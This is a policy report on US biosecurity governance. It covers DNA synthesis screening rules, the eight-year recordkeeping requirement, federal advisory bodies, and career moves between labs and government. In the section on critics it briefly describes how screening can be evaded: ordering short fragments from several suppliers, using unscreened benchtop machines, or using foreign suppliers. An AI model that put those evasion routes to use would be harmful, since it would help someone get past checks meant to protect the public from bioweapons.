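Quartz (2026) reported that opponents of compulsory screening focus on the difficulty of deciding which sequences are dangerous. This is a serious problem. In 2006 the government's biosecurity advisers found no consensus among scientists on how to identify the relevant sequences, and in 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could predict from a genetic sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. A list that is too broad would delay harmless research, and one that is too narrow would miss new threats.

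Supporters can answer that suppliers already have to make these decisions, and each makes them somewhat differently. A common list would at least be consistent, and the Senate bill has a procedure for exempting harmless sequences. Prediction has also improved since 2010. But neither the bill nor the November policy removes the scientific uncertainty. Both move the decision from companies to government, so its quality will depend on whether Commerce or NIST can get good advice.

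Other critics worry about cost and competition. Large companies can spread the expense of screening across many orders, so a mandatory rule might protect them from smaller rivals. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), who support screening, accept in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that this could happen. They want public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small firms don't have to build their own systems. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out that several screening tools are already free.

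Free software covers only part of the cost, because staff still have to investigate the orders it flags. AEI also drew on interviews with companies and scientists who had publicly supported legislation, and they may not be the ones who would find it hardest to comply. The industry's support is good evidence that established suppliers can tolerate a rule, but weaker evidence that a new company with five employees could.

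Some of the letter's signatories think the new rules are too easy to evade. Esvelt told *Science* that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them together. He still welcomed the November policy because it would make misuse harder. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio, whose two co-founders signed the letter, reported that screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself because of new methods for assembling genomes from short pieces. They are supporting ways to screen shorter pieces, but they say screening may one day become less useful than they had hoped.

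Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who did not sign, pointed out two other gaps. Scientists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, and the policy sets no requirements for the benchtop machines that laboratories already own. It only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back. Gronvall supports screening as one measure among several, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

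An American rule also has limited reach abroad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, though others may screen privately. Mehta and Hopkins reply that the United States accounts for about 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, so many foreign suppliers would comply to keep American customers. They estimate that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. That would be a large gain, but an attacker overseas could still look for a supplier that doesn't follow the US rules.

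There is also disagreement about whether states or the federal government should write the rules. Epstein and colleagues report that when Maryland considered a screening law in 2021, the Maryland Tech Council opposed it partly because different state laws might conflict. The letter's signatories shared this concern but still invited states to act. One of them argued in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules, and that the country needed one federal standard with audits and penalties. State laws based on the same guidelines would conflict less, but only if the guidelines stayed the same, and the federal government has changed its own several times since 2023.

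### Where did the eight-year recordkeeping rule come from?

Recordkeeping is the best provision for testing the influence of protein designers. Baker and Church made logging a central part of their January 2024 editorial, Baker signed the 2026 letter, and the November policy requires suppliers to keep records. But most of the history, which Epstein and colleagues trace in detail, took place before the editorial:

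- **December 2006:** the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory body, recommended compulsory common standards for screening, recordkeeping and checks on customers.
- **November 2009:** the DNA companies' consortium, the IGSC, asked its members to keep written screening records for eight years.
- **October 2010:** HHS recommended eight years for all suppliers of double-stranded DNA. It took the figure from the time limit for prosecuting people who possess biological agents without a peaceful reason.
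- **October 2023:** HHS reduced its recommendation to three years, or up to eight if possible, and also asked laboratories to record transfers of sequences of concern.
- **January 2024:** Baker and Church called for manufacturers to log all synthesis and deposit the records in secure repositories.
- **April 2024:** OSTP required at least three years for suppliers to federally funded researchers.
- **September 2024:** the IGSC confirmed eight years in a new version of its protocol.
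- **June 2026:** the open letter asked Congress for compulsory recordkeeping, without giving a number of years.
- **November 2026:** the White House required at least eight years.

The letter didn't contain a number, so it can't be the source of the change from three years to eight. The obvious sources are the IGSC's rule and the 2010 HHS guidance. Officials may have adopted what the largest suppliers were already doing, which would also have been the easiest choice to defend to the industry. The longer period changes little for IGSC members, so it will mostly affect suppliers outside the consortium.

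The number of years companies keep records also matters less than what the records contain and who can search them. Suppose an attacker orders 30 pieces of a virus from three companies, and no single piece looks suspicious. After an outbreak, investigators could sequence the virus's genome and ask each company to search for matching orders. This would work only if the companies had kept the ordered sequences, not just a note that each order passed screening, and if the investigators knew which companies to ask.

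Baker and Church's repositories would have made that search easier, since investigators could have looked in a few places instead of contacting every supplier. The letter's signatories asked that suppliers store sequence data, including data on harmless-looking pieces, but did not mention repositories. The November policy leaves the records with suppliers. S. 3741's shared system for detecting split orders is closer to Church's 2004 clearinghouse, which would also have looked for related orders at other companies. Such a system would check orders before the DNA shipped, whereas the repositories were for emergencies.

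Church therefore plausibly anticipated part of the Senate bill, but others, including Weathers, had also made similar suggestions before the bill appeared.

### How much credit can protein designers take?

The other provisions of the November policy have a similar history. The table lists an earlier version of each provision and the designers' request closest to it.

| Provision | Earlier version | Closest request from designers |
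|---|---|---|
| Grant holders buy only from suppliers that screen | Federal advisory board, 2006; OSTP, 2024 | March 2024 pledge to buy only from such suppliers |
| Screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides | HHS, 2023; OSTP had planned it for October 2026 | None in their best-known proposals |
| Keep records for eight years | IGSC, 2009; HHS, 2010 | Logging of all synthesis, January 2024 |
| Machines check a sequence before making it | HHS, 2023 | The same request, January 2024 |
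| Loss of funding for up to five years | Trump's order, May 2025 | None in their best-known proposals |

The White House now requires roughly what Baker and Church asked for on benchtop machines, at least for those that grant holders buy. This rule matches their request more closely than the one for records does. But HHS guidance had already recommended in October 2023 that manufacturers build such checks into their machines, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes. Baker and Church therefore didn't introduce the idea, though they may have helped keep it under consideration.

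The letter's timing also makes it a weak explanation for the policy, which was already ten months overdue when the letter came out. Officials may have settled most of the text by then. The signatories were writing to Congress, not to OSTP, and wanted a law for the whole market. They could have hurried officials, or reassured them that the industry and AI companies wouldn't object, but nobody in government has said so publicly. Monrad and colleagues thanked "champions inside and outside of government" for the policy without naming them.

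There is better evidence that the letter reached Congress. The Congressional Research Service quoted it in a November briefing for members and listed advancing the signatories' efforts among the options for Congress. On 24 June, three weeks after the letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked OSTP what further screening and "traceability" measures it recommended for synthesis companies and their customers, and what new powers it needed from Congress. The date and subject are consistent with the letter's influence, but "traceability" is a common word in this debate, and the senator could have had many other reasons to ask.

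Congress was also paying more attention before the letter. Mehta and Hopkins counted three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 from 2022 to early 2026, including bills, orders, reports and letters from members of Congress. A Senate bill was already in committee and an overdue White House policy was on the way, so screening would probably have stayed on the agenda in 2026 without the letter.

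Designers' support may still have been useful, because it is harder to argue that screening would cripple research when Baker, a Nobel laureate who depends on cheap DNA, asks for a screening law. A senator's staff might reasonably give his support more weight than another endorsement from a biosecurity organisation. But Baker was one of 69 main signatories, and DNA companies, which would bear much more of the cost, had already endorsed the Senate bill in January.

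## Who sits on the official advisory bodies?

David Baker signed an open letter to Congress without needing anyone's permission, but scientists can join an official advisory body only if someone in government appoints them. These bodies mostly answer questions that officials have chosen. Their advantages are that officials have asked for the advice and much of the discussion is public.

Three official US advisory bodies dealt with biosecurity or biological AI between 2023 and 2026. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the government on research that could be dangerous. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advises the White House on almost any scientific topic. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) advises Congress and the government on competing with China in biotechnology. Biologists and engineers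 have sat on all three, but few of them design proteins or build biological AI models.

### How does a federal advisory committee work?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outside experts who advise the executive branch. An agency does not have to follow a committee's advice, but it must give the committee a written charter, balance the members' points of view, announce meetings in advance and normally open them to the public.

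Officials keep a good deal of control over the NSABB. Under its charter, reproduced in NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members for terms of up to four years and chooses the chair. An NIH employee calls each meeting, approves the agenda and can end the meeting early. Federal departments also send non-voting members. The board's estimated budget is about $147,000 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time.

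The rule on balance leaves much to judgement. The NSABB's charter suggests more than 20 kinds of expertise, from plant health to export controls. Computing and AI are not among them, although the secretary can add other fields. Another HHS committee, the National Biodefense Science Board, has firmer rules. It reserves four of its 13 seats for industry and four for academia, according to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*. Protein designers could apply until 22 November 2026 to serve unpaid three-year terms.

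Members of the NSABB count as temporary government employees and must disclose their personal, professional and financial interests. According to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023), an official reminded them to leave the meeting if a discussion could affect those interests, or appear to. Some of the best-known protein designers have founded companies, and a designer whose company sells AI models might have to leave when the board discusses regulating those models.

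Committees of the National Academies also provide advice. The government set up the NSABB after a 2004 Academies study identified seven kinds of experiment that could make biological weapons easier to develop, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025).

The board's best-known advice had little effect. In 2011 it recommended that two research teams leave the key mutations out of their papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. Michael Imperiale, one of the board's first members, told a National Academies workshop that the journals, the researchers and NIH did not follow this recommendation. The board later supported publishing revised versions of the papers.

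Officials can also replace the advisers. In July 2014 they dismissed 11 of the NSABB's 23 members by email on a Sunday night, Begley and Morgan (2014) reported for Reuters. In April 2026 the Trump administration dismissed without explanation all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation (Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*).

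Since officials choose the members, a policy that matches a committee's advice may only show that they appointed people who already agreed with them.

### What did the NSABB recommend in 2023?

In February 2022 NIH asked the board to review two sets of rules. One dealt with "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The other dealt with experiments that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The board approved 13 recommendations unanimously on 27 January 2023 and published its report that March. The main ones were:

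- **More pathogens:** federal officials should review any experiment likely to turn a pathogen into a serious pandemic threat, even if the original pathogen was fairly mild.
- **Fewer exemptions:** vaccine development and disease surveillance should lose their blanket exemptions, with a faster review for urgent work.
- **No fixed list:** the dual-use rules should cover all human, animal and plant pathogens, instead of 15 listed agents and toxins, if an experiment could produce one of seven dangerous effects.
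- **Private research:** the same oversight should apply whoever pays for the work.
- **One policy:** the government should combine the two sets of rules and explain its decisions more openly.

In its recommendation to drop the fixed list, the board did not recommend reviewing in silico research, such as bioinformatics and modelling, for dual-use risks at that time. This was the advice that mattered most to protein designers. The board did want researchers and institutions to be aware of the risks, and the government to keep reassessing them as the methods improved.

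The minutes record no debate about this advice at the January meeting. Members mostly discussed virology laboratories and how much work the new reviews would create. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) also focused on pathogen experiments in their *New York Times* coverage of the vote. ChatGPT had been released only eight weeks earlier, and few people outside the field were worried about AI-designed proteins.

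Protein designers don't seem to have asked the board for the exemption. NIH's *Compiled Written Public Comments to the National Science Advisory Board on Biosecurity* (2023) contains 16 submissions, mostly from virologists, along with bioethicists, biosafety staff and biosecurity specialists. None of the people who wrote them or the nine who spoke at the meeting is known for protein design. Several virologists feared that more paperwork would delay work on vaccines and antiviral drugs. Tom Inglesby welcomed the proposals, while Gigi Gronvall, from the same centre at Johns Hopkins, thought they covered too much research.

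One submission did discuss computer modelling. A group of Japanese and British researchers wanted to stop experiments that create enhanced pandemic pathogens, and argued that simulations and genetic analysis could answer many of the same questions more safely. In 2023 that was a reasonable argument for leaving in silico research unregulated, but it weakens as models get better at designing things that work.

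The board's 13 voting members at the time included two people from fields close to protein design: Pamela Silver, a synthetic biologist at Harvard, and Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer in Atlanta who has built artificial proteins that control genes. Another member managed environmental health and safety at Ginkgo Bioworks. Drew Endy was on an earlier roster (NSABB, 2016). Bioengineers have had seats for years, but none of these members was known mainly for building AI models.

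In November 2024 officials finally gave the board a task that directly concerned designers when they asked it how to identify and reduce the risks of in silico research, biological design tools and the datasets behind them. The board was to explore options such as testing models for dangerous abilities, checking who uses them, and giving researchers controlled access instead of publishing the weights. Rachel Levinson, a former OSTP official who became chair in January 2025, said she looked forward to hearing from experts in AI and computational biology (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025)).

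The board does not appear to have produced an answer. NIH lists no meeting after the one where officials assigned the task. It lists only five voting members, including Haynes but not Silver. The charter NIH displays dates from April 2024 and would have lapsed in April 2026 unless HHS renewed it. Federal law still requires the government to have such a board, so HHS could appoint new members and start again.

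### Did PCAST give protein designers a voice in the White House?

Under President Biden, protein designers had unusually good access to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) through two members who signed the March 2024 pledge, co-chair Frances Arnold and Eric Horvitz. Arnold won the Nobel Prize in 2018 for directed evolution, a way to improve enzymes by repeatedly mutating them and selecting the best. According to Scientific American, 19 of the council's 28 members were academic researchers.

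Biden's AI order asked PCAST for a report on how AI could help research, and the council delivered *Supercharging Research* in April 2024. The report largely kept to that question. Its main recommendations concerned shared computing power, access to federal data, collaboration between scientists and AI developers, and responsible use. It made no separate recommendation on DNA screening or biological models.

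Arnold and Horvitz's seats on PCAST show only that they had access to officials. They could have raised biosecurity in private, and Horvitz was already working on the screening problem at Microsoft. OSTP released its screening framework the same month, but nothing in the published record connects either of them to its wording.

President Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in January 2025. It was to have up to 24 members from industry, universities and government, and to strengthen American leadership in new technologies (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, 2025). Fourteen months later, he named the first 13 members. Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all were current or former chief executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison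 of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The only university scientist was the physicist John Martinis. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists.

AI companies thus gained a place that academic researchers had largely lost. Some of the new members have an interest in biology. Huang's company helped develop the genome model Evo 2, and Fred Ehrsam runs a neurotechnology start-up. But an executive whose company sells chips for training biological models may see the risks differently from a professor who designs proteins. The White House said it would appoint more members, so it could still add a protein designer.

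The council is also closely connected to the people who write biosecurity policy. One co-chair, Michael Kratsios, runs OSTP, which approved the July 2026 research policy. He said PCAST would focus on how new technologies affect American workers and how the country can stay ahead.

### Why has the biotechnology commission had so much success in Congress?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), and four of its 11 commissioners are members of Congress, two from each chamber and two from each party. The other seven come from industry, universities and past government service (NSCEB). Senator Todd Young chairs the commission. Other commissioners include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Angela Belcher, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who modifies viruses to assemble battery materials. Of all the commissioners,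 Belcher probably does the work closest to protein design.

The vice chair, Michelle Rozo, is a molecular biologist by training. When the commission published its main report in April 2025, Rozo told a House subcommittee that biotechnology was approaching a "ChatGPT moment" as AI models learned to predict protein structures and design drugs (Rozo, 2025, *Testimony of Dr. Michelle Rozo*). Rozo worried most that China would benefit first, saying that the United States lacked a federal strategy, research funding had stagnated, and too few investors were interested in uses of biotechnology outside medicine. The proposed remedies included simpler routes to market and exemptions from unnecessary regulation for some products.

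No other body described here has a record in Congress comparable to the commission's. By 1 June 2026, members had taken up 35 of its recommendations in some form, according to NSCEB (2026). They had introduced 27 bills containing its recommendations, and 26 provisions reflecting them "in full or in part" had become law.

These are the commission's own figures, and they probably overstate its success a little, because a recommendation can count once a single bill includes it, even if that bill never leaves committee. The figures also cover far more than biosecurity. Of the five bills introduced that May, two were about the biotechnology workforce, one about factories for testing production, one about measurement standards and one about diplomacy. The commission claims only partial credit for the Cotton-Klobuchar screening bill, which it says reflects "components" of one recommendation.

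Still, the commission has a big advantage over most advisers because some commissioners can introduce legislation themselves if a scientist persuades them. Representative Ro Khanna, a commissioner, sponsored both of the May workforce bills. He and fellow commissioner Stephanie Bice were also among the sponsors of a bill for a government investment fund. The commission's staff also kept promoting its ideas after the main report came out, and visited 22 states.

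There is little sign that protein designers shaped the agenda. In its June newsletter, the commission described the main signatories of the open letter on DNA screening as "AI and national security leaders" and named the companies of three AI chief executives. It did not mention Baker or the other life scientists who signed, though it may have chosen the names most likely to interest Congress.

The commission held a closing event on 17 November and will dissolve on 31 December 2026, according to Pandora Report. Others will then have to advocate for its bills.

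### How did in silico research stay outside the rules?

The treatment of in silico research is a useful test of these bodies' influence, because the NSABB gave clear advice about it and the government has issued two policies since. The first, which OSTP issued in May 2024, combined the two older sets of rules, as the board had recommended. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says the board's report informed the policy. It did not require researchers to submit purely computational work for review, but it encouraged institutions to watch for models that could directly help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

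The 2024 policy therefore went a little further than the NSABB had. Officials evidently thought the question was still open, since they sent it back to the board that November. At a 2025 National Academies workshop, many participants defended open sharing of models and data, which lets other scientists check results and develop treatments. Several also warned that biological models might give people abilities that existing rules were not written to cover.

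Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, withholds federal money from "dangerous gain-of-function" research. It leaves scientists free to develop biological models and software, and to use them to design new biological agents, as long as the work is done entirely on a computer and involves no foreign "entity of concern" (U.S. Government).

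A designer in Seattle can therefore train a model on viral proteins and publish the designs. The policy applies if the same designer seeks a federal grant to make one of the viruses and the result might be more transmissible or escape a vaccine. The university would have to assess the risks and benefits, and an independent national panel would then review the project before any agency could fund it. A researcher who fails to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

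The foreign exception could matter more to protein designers than the rules on viruses. Trump's 2025 order named China as an example of a country of concern, and some signatories of the March 2024 pledge worked there. An American laboratory that used federal money to build a model with one of those signatories could break the policy even if nobody handled a pathogen. The details will depend on official lists of countries, institutions and people.

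The closest evidence that protein designers argued for the exemption is the December 2024 letter to NIST from Rosetta Commons researchers, who wanted evidence of risk before any restrictions on in silico research. But they were writing to a different agency about a different decision. The researchers may have made the same case to OSTP later, but no public record shows that they did.

Suspended grants were a more pressing concern for other scientists. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology protested that officials had suspended dozens under Trump's order, including some for research it considered essential to public health (ASM). The Institute for Progress had strongly supported the NSABB's recommendations, especially a single policy for all federally funded research (IFP's *Mitigating Risks from Dual Use Research*). The biosecurity specialists most interested in biological models,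 such as Jassi Pannu and Tom Inglesby, wanted more oversight of these models.

The NSABB has a stronger claim than the protein designers to have influenced the 2026 policy, because it gave its advice three years earlier and the policy largely matched it. But leaving computational work alone was also the easiest choice. The main federal law with enforceable penalties in this area covers the possession, use and transfer of dangerous agents, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). It does not cover AI models. The Trump administration also wanted American companies to lead in AI, and might well have exempted their research regardless of the board's advice.

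The board's influence is clearer in another part of the policy. The seven outcomes that make an experiment dangerous, such as altering which species a pathogen can infect, are almost the same as those in the government's 2012 rules. The NSABB drew up that list in 2007, building on the 2004 National Academies study, and officials have kept most of its wording through several rewrites of the policy.

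Outside scientists will have some say in how the new policy works. The panel that reviews risky projects must include experts in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, cybersecurity and ethics. The required fields do not include AI or protein design, though the panel can add others. That could become a problem when the panel has to judge an AI-designed virus whose designer cannot fully explain why it works.

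The group that OSTP must convene to monitor AI and biology will consist of officials from different agencies. A protein designer could advise it if invited, or join it by taking a government job.

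## Who moves between laboratories, NGOs and government?

A scientist in government can read a draft policy, suggest different wording and find out who else objected to it. Outside advisers can rarely do any of this. Life scientists take government jobs quite often, and several have worked there on AI and biosecurity in recent years, but none appears to be a protein designer.

### What are the routes into government?

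Scientists who move straight from a laboratory into policy work usually do so through a fellowship. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists with doctorates in federal agencies and congressional offices, usually for an initial year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service also places people with expertise in AI or biotechnology, and receives money from some of the same philanthropies that fund biosecurity groups. The Rosetta Commons fellowship instead placed a policy specialist among protein designers.

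Stephanie Guerra, who has a Harvard doctorate in biological and biomedical sciences, entered policy work through fellowships at the National Academies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank. NCMBC's *Bio* then lists Guerra as OSTP's senior policy adviser for biosecurity. In October 2024 NIST named Guerra as the contact for its request for information on biological AI models.

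Agencies can also borrow employees from universities and qualifying non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, for up to two years with a possible extension of two more. This suits a professor better than resigning. White House offices borrow staff from other agencies too. Sara Brenner, who took over the White House pandemic office in July 2026, was on loan from HHS, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*.

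The president's team chooses people for the most senior White House posts, and they usually leave when the president does. AI testing bodies need staff who can run experiments on AI models, and most people with that experience work for AI companies. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then chose Chris Fall instead. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic.

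People also leave government for think tanks, universities and companies. Andrew Hebbeler, who co-wrote the recommendations of the 2025 protein design workshop for CEPI, previously worked at OSTP. At least eight signatories of the June 2026 letter that FAI published listed a former federal post, though David Baker did not. One of the eight, Sandeep Patel, once led a division of the agency that funds emergency medicines and now runs a company called Catalyze.

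The table sets out seven careers. Cohen's comes mainly from MATS's *Byron Cohen*.

| Person | Training | Government work | Work outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephanie Guerra | Biological and biomedical sciences | Veterans Affairs; OSTP; Commerce Department, 2024 | Council on Strategic Risks; RAND |
| Byron Cohen | Epidemiology | White House pandemic office, on oversight of research; DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), on disease surveillance and AI risk | RAND |
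| Beth Cameron | Biology | National Security Council (NSC), on health security and biodefence, including from 2021 | NTI; Brown University |
| Gerald Parker | Veterinary medicine | Army infectious disease institute; Defense, HHS and Homeland Security; NSC, 2025 | Texas A&M University |
| Raj Panjabi | Medicine | White House, on biosecurity and pandemics, including in 2023 | Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense |
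| Jaime Yassif | Biophysics | Defense Department; HHS | Open Philanthropy; NTI |
| David Relman | Medicine | Biden White House, on pandemic response | Stanford University |

### Have any protein designers taken these jobs?

None of the seven trained mainly in protein design, and neither did Michelle Rozo, the molecular biologist who became vice chair of the biotechnology commission. No public biography seems to show a protein designer taking a White House biosecurity post or a job at CAISI between 2023 and late 2026. Yassif has the closest background, a Berkeley doctorate in biophysics according to NTI, but has made a career in biosecurity policy.

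The count of zero could be slightly low, because agencies seldom publish biographies of junior staff. The government also employs many people who engineer proteins, for example in NIH's vaccine research, but they work in laboratories and have no particular role in writing rules for AI models or DNA orders.

Designers have good reasons to stay out of government. A young scientist who spends a year or two in Washington publishes fewer papers and wins fewer grants, and a designer willing to leave the university can earn far more at a biotechnology company. Rosetta Commons researchers made a similar complaint to NIST in 2024, when they asked for policy fellowships that fit a scientific career. The AAAS route works best for people like Guerra, who had already decided to work on policy.

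### What do people take with them?

Technical knowledge can improve even a short document. NIST's 2024 request separated protein design tools from tools for assembling genomes or designing viral vectors (viruses altered to carry genes into cells). An official who knew only chatbots might have missed these distinctions. NIST named Guerra only as the contact, so it isn't clear how much of the request Guerra wrote.

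People also carry habits from one job to the next. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi said to wait, because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal a real emergency. Emergency-room data from the area showed no unusual rise in cases.

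Three years later Panjabi proposed the same approach for AI, with three warning signs and an action to go with each:

- **An amateur uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement:** independent evaluators should test AI models before release.
- **Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory:** biological design tools should carry watermarks and tracing features.
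- **AI greatly reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires:** screening should expand at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that customers operate remotely, and on benchtop machines.

The second action would require protein designers to build the watermarks. A watermark helps to trace an order only if the software added it before the order arrived, and an attacker could choose an older tool without one. Still, agreeing in advance on what would count as alarming is a useful idea. Panjabi reached it by starting with what an official might see, whereas a protein designer would probably have started with what the models can predict.

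### Has anyone carried an old proposal into a new policy?

No documented case concerns biological AI models. The two nearest involve pandemic preparedness and pathogen research.

In May 2018 the Trump administration eliminated the NSC's senior post for global health security. Williams reports in *Head of Global Health Security Ousted from White House* that Cameron, who had led that work under President Obama and was by then at NTI, said it was unclear who at the White House would now be in charge during a pandemic. When Biden took office, his team asked Cameron to leave NTI and rebuild the office (NTI). Cameron had wanted the White House to have such an office and then ran it. But Biden's team must have wanted it back before asking anyone to rebuild it, so the appointment is weak evidence that Cameron persuaded them.

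Parker's case is closer to the subject. CBS News reported that Parker had headed the NSABB under Biden, when the board was drafting recommendations on risky pathogen research. The board wanted privately funded work covered too, and Parker was the NSC's senior director for biosecurity when Trump's May 2025 order called for a strategy to do that. The timing and substance are consistent with Parker having influenced the order, but the whole board had voted for the recommendation, and no published draft or account shows what Parker contributed. The order also halted funding for some research that the board had only wanted officials to review.

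Some people have helped write a policy and then campaigned for a stronger one. Dean Ball, for example, worked at OSTP in 2025 on the AI Action Plan, whose screening requirement covered only federally funded institutions. By June 2026 he was a senior fellow at FAI and had signed the open letter to Congress.

### Do these moves improve policy or narrow it?

The argument for moving between these sectors is mostly about competence. An official who has worked in a laboratory can spot a rule that no laboratory could follow, and an experienced official knows which agency will object and why. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise. Without it, officials depend on AI companies to explain the companies' own products.

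The worry is that a small group of people keeps moving between these organisations. Guerra, Cohen and Jeff Alstott, whose advice resembled Biden's AI order, have all worked for both the White House and RAND. In *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026), Guerra called for layers of defence against AI-enabled bioweapons. In August 2026 Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, who had been Biden's homeland security adviser, and colleagues published recommendations on governing biological AI tools, with an appendix of legislative proposals. The contributing authors included Ashish Jha, Biden's COVID-19 coordinator, and Cameron.

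These people are well qualified, and the range of advice can narrow without anyone behaving improperly. Someone who has spent ten years studying the misuse of biology will tend to see a new protein model first as a possible weapon. A protein designer would also ask how a six-month review would affect a vaccine project.

The record only partly supports this worry. Biden's AI order did set a lower reporting threshold for biological models. But the White House had a large biosecurity staff when officials wrote the May 2024 research policy, and the policy still left purely computational work out of mandatory review. If the specialists inside government wanted strict controls on protein design, they mostly didn't get them.

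### What did the departures of 2025 and 2026 do to researchers' access?

By the end of Biden's term as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security, former officials said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Under Trump there were times when nobody did so full-time. The main changes were these:

- **January to June 2025:** the Trump administration inherited six employees at the pandemic office, which Congress had created by law in 2022. All six had left by the end of June, according to Think Global Health.
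- **July 2025:** Parker resigned from the NSC, which left its biosecurity directorate empty as well. News reports in February had said that Parker would lead the pandemic office, to the "palpable relief" of infectious disease experts (STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*), but that appointment never happened.
- **Summer 2025:** Lynne Parker left OSTP and the job of running PCAST after the AI Action Plan came out (FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan*).
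- **April 2026:** Burns left CAISI after four days, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, and Fall took over.
- **July 2026:** Brenner became the pandemic office's only official, and Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist, returned to the NSC. Fall resigned from CAISI after three months (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

In between, the White House relied on a changing group of temporary staff. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that these included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience of the subject and an Air Force doctor. Reorganisations also broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats.

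Not everyone sees the changes as purely a loss. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* points out that presidents have organised this work differently for a century, and that a separate pandemic office had divided it from the rest of biodefence. But it agrees that too few officials remain. A White House official defended the administration by calling Biden's screening policy inadequate despite the many staff who worked on it. The criticism has some merit, because the larger team had let DNA suppliers certify themselves.

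The replacement was very late, though. A former official told NOTUS that Trump's biosecurity policies were overdue because the staff working on them at the NSC and OSTP kept changing. Most of the critics spoke anonymously, and some were defending their former offices, but several had served under both presidents.

Because of the vacancies, a scientist who had explained AI-designed sequences to an official in 2024 would likely have had to find that person's replacement in 2025 and start again, perhaps more than once. Few laboratory heads have time for this. No published account, however, describes a protein designer who lost a meeting for this reason.

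AI companies deal directly with government officials. OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters in July 2025, and in 2026 it briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. High turnover therefore probably favours organisations with their own Washington staff, even if nobody intends it to.

Scientists who worked with a permanent agency may have lost less. EBRC and NIST produced their report on screening standards in 2025, during the White House departures. CAISI has also kept some political support. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote that more research by its "informed experts" would help American AI developers compete. NIST will need people who can judge whether an unfamiliar protein would work for its new screening duties, and protein designers are better prepared for that job than for most White House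 posts.

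## What part do these researchers play at the WHO and the Biological Weapons Convention?

Protein designers have had very little direct part in the work of international bodies, which choose their scientists differently from NIST. NIST can hire a protein designer to judge an unfamiliar protein, while the World Health Organization (WHO) appoints expert advisers, mostly from public health and biosafety. Only governments make decisions under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, and they must all agree. Scientists can join a government's delegation, brief diplomats as invited experts or speak at side events.

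### Who advises the WHO?

In September 2022 the WHO published a global framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It covers laboratory safety, laboratory security and the oversight of research that someone could misuse. Governments can use it as a starting point for national rules, but they don't have to follow it. It probably matters most in countries that have no such rules yet.

The WHO then created an advisory group to help put the framework into practice. The WHO called for applicants and appointed 20 members for two years, according to its *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*. Members serve as individuals, may not take instructions from any government, and must be free of any real, potential or apparent conflict of interest. This conflict-of-interest rule is stricter than the NSABB's and could keep out a protein designer with a start-up.

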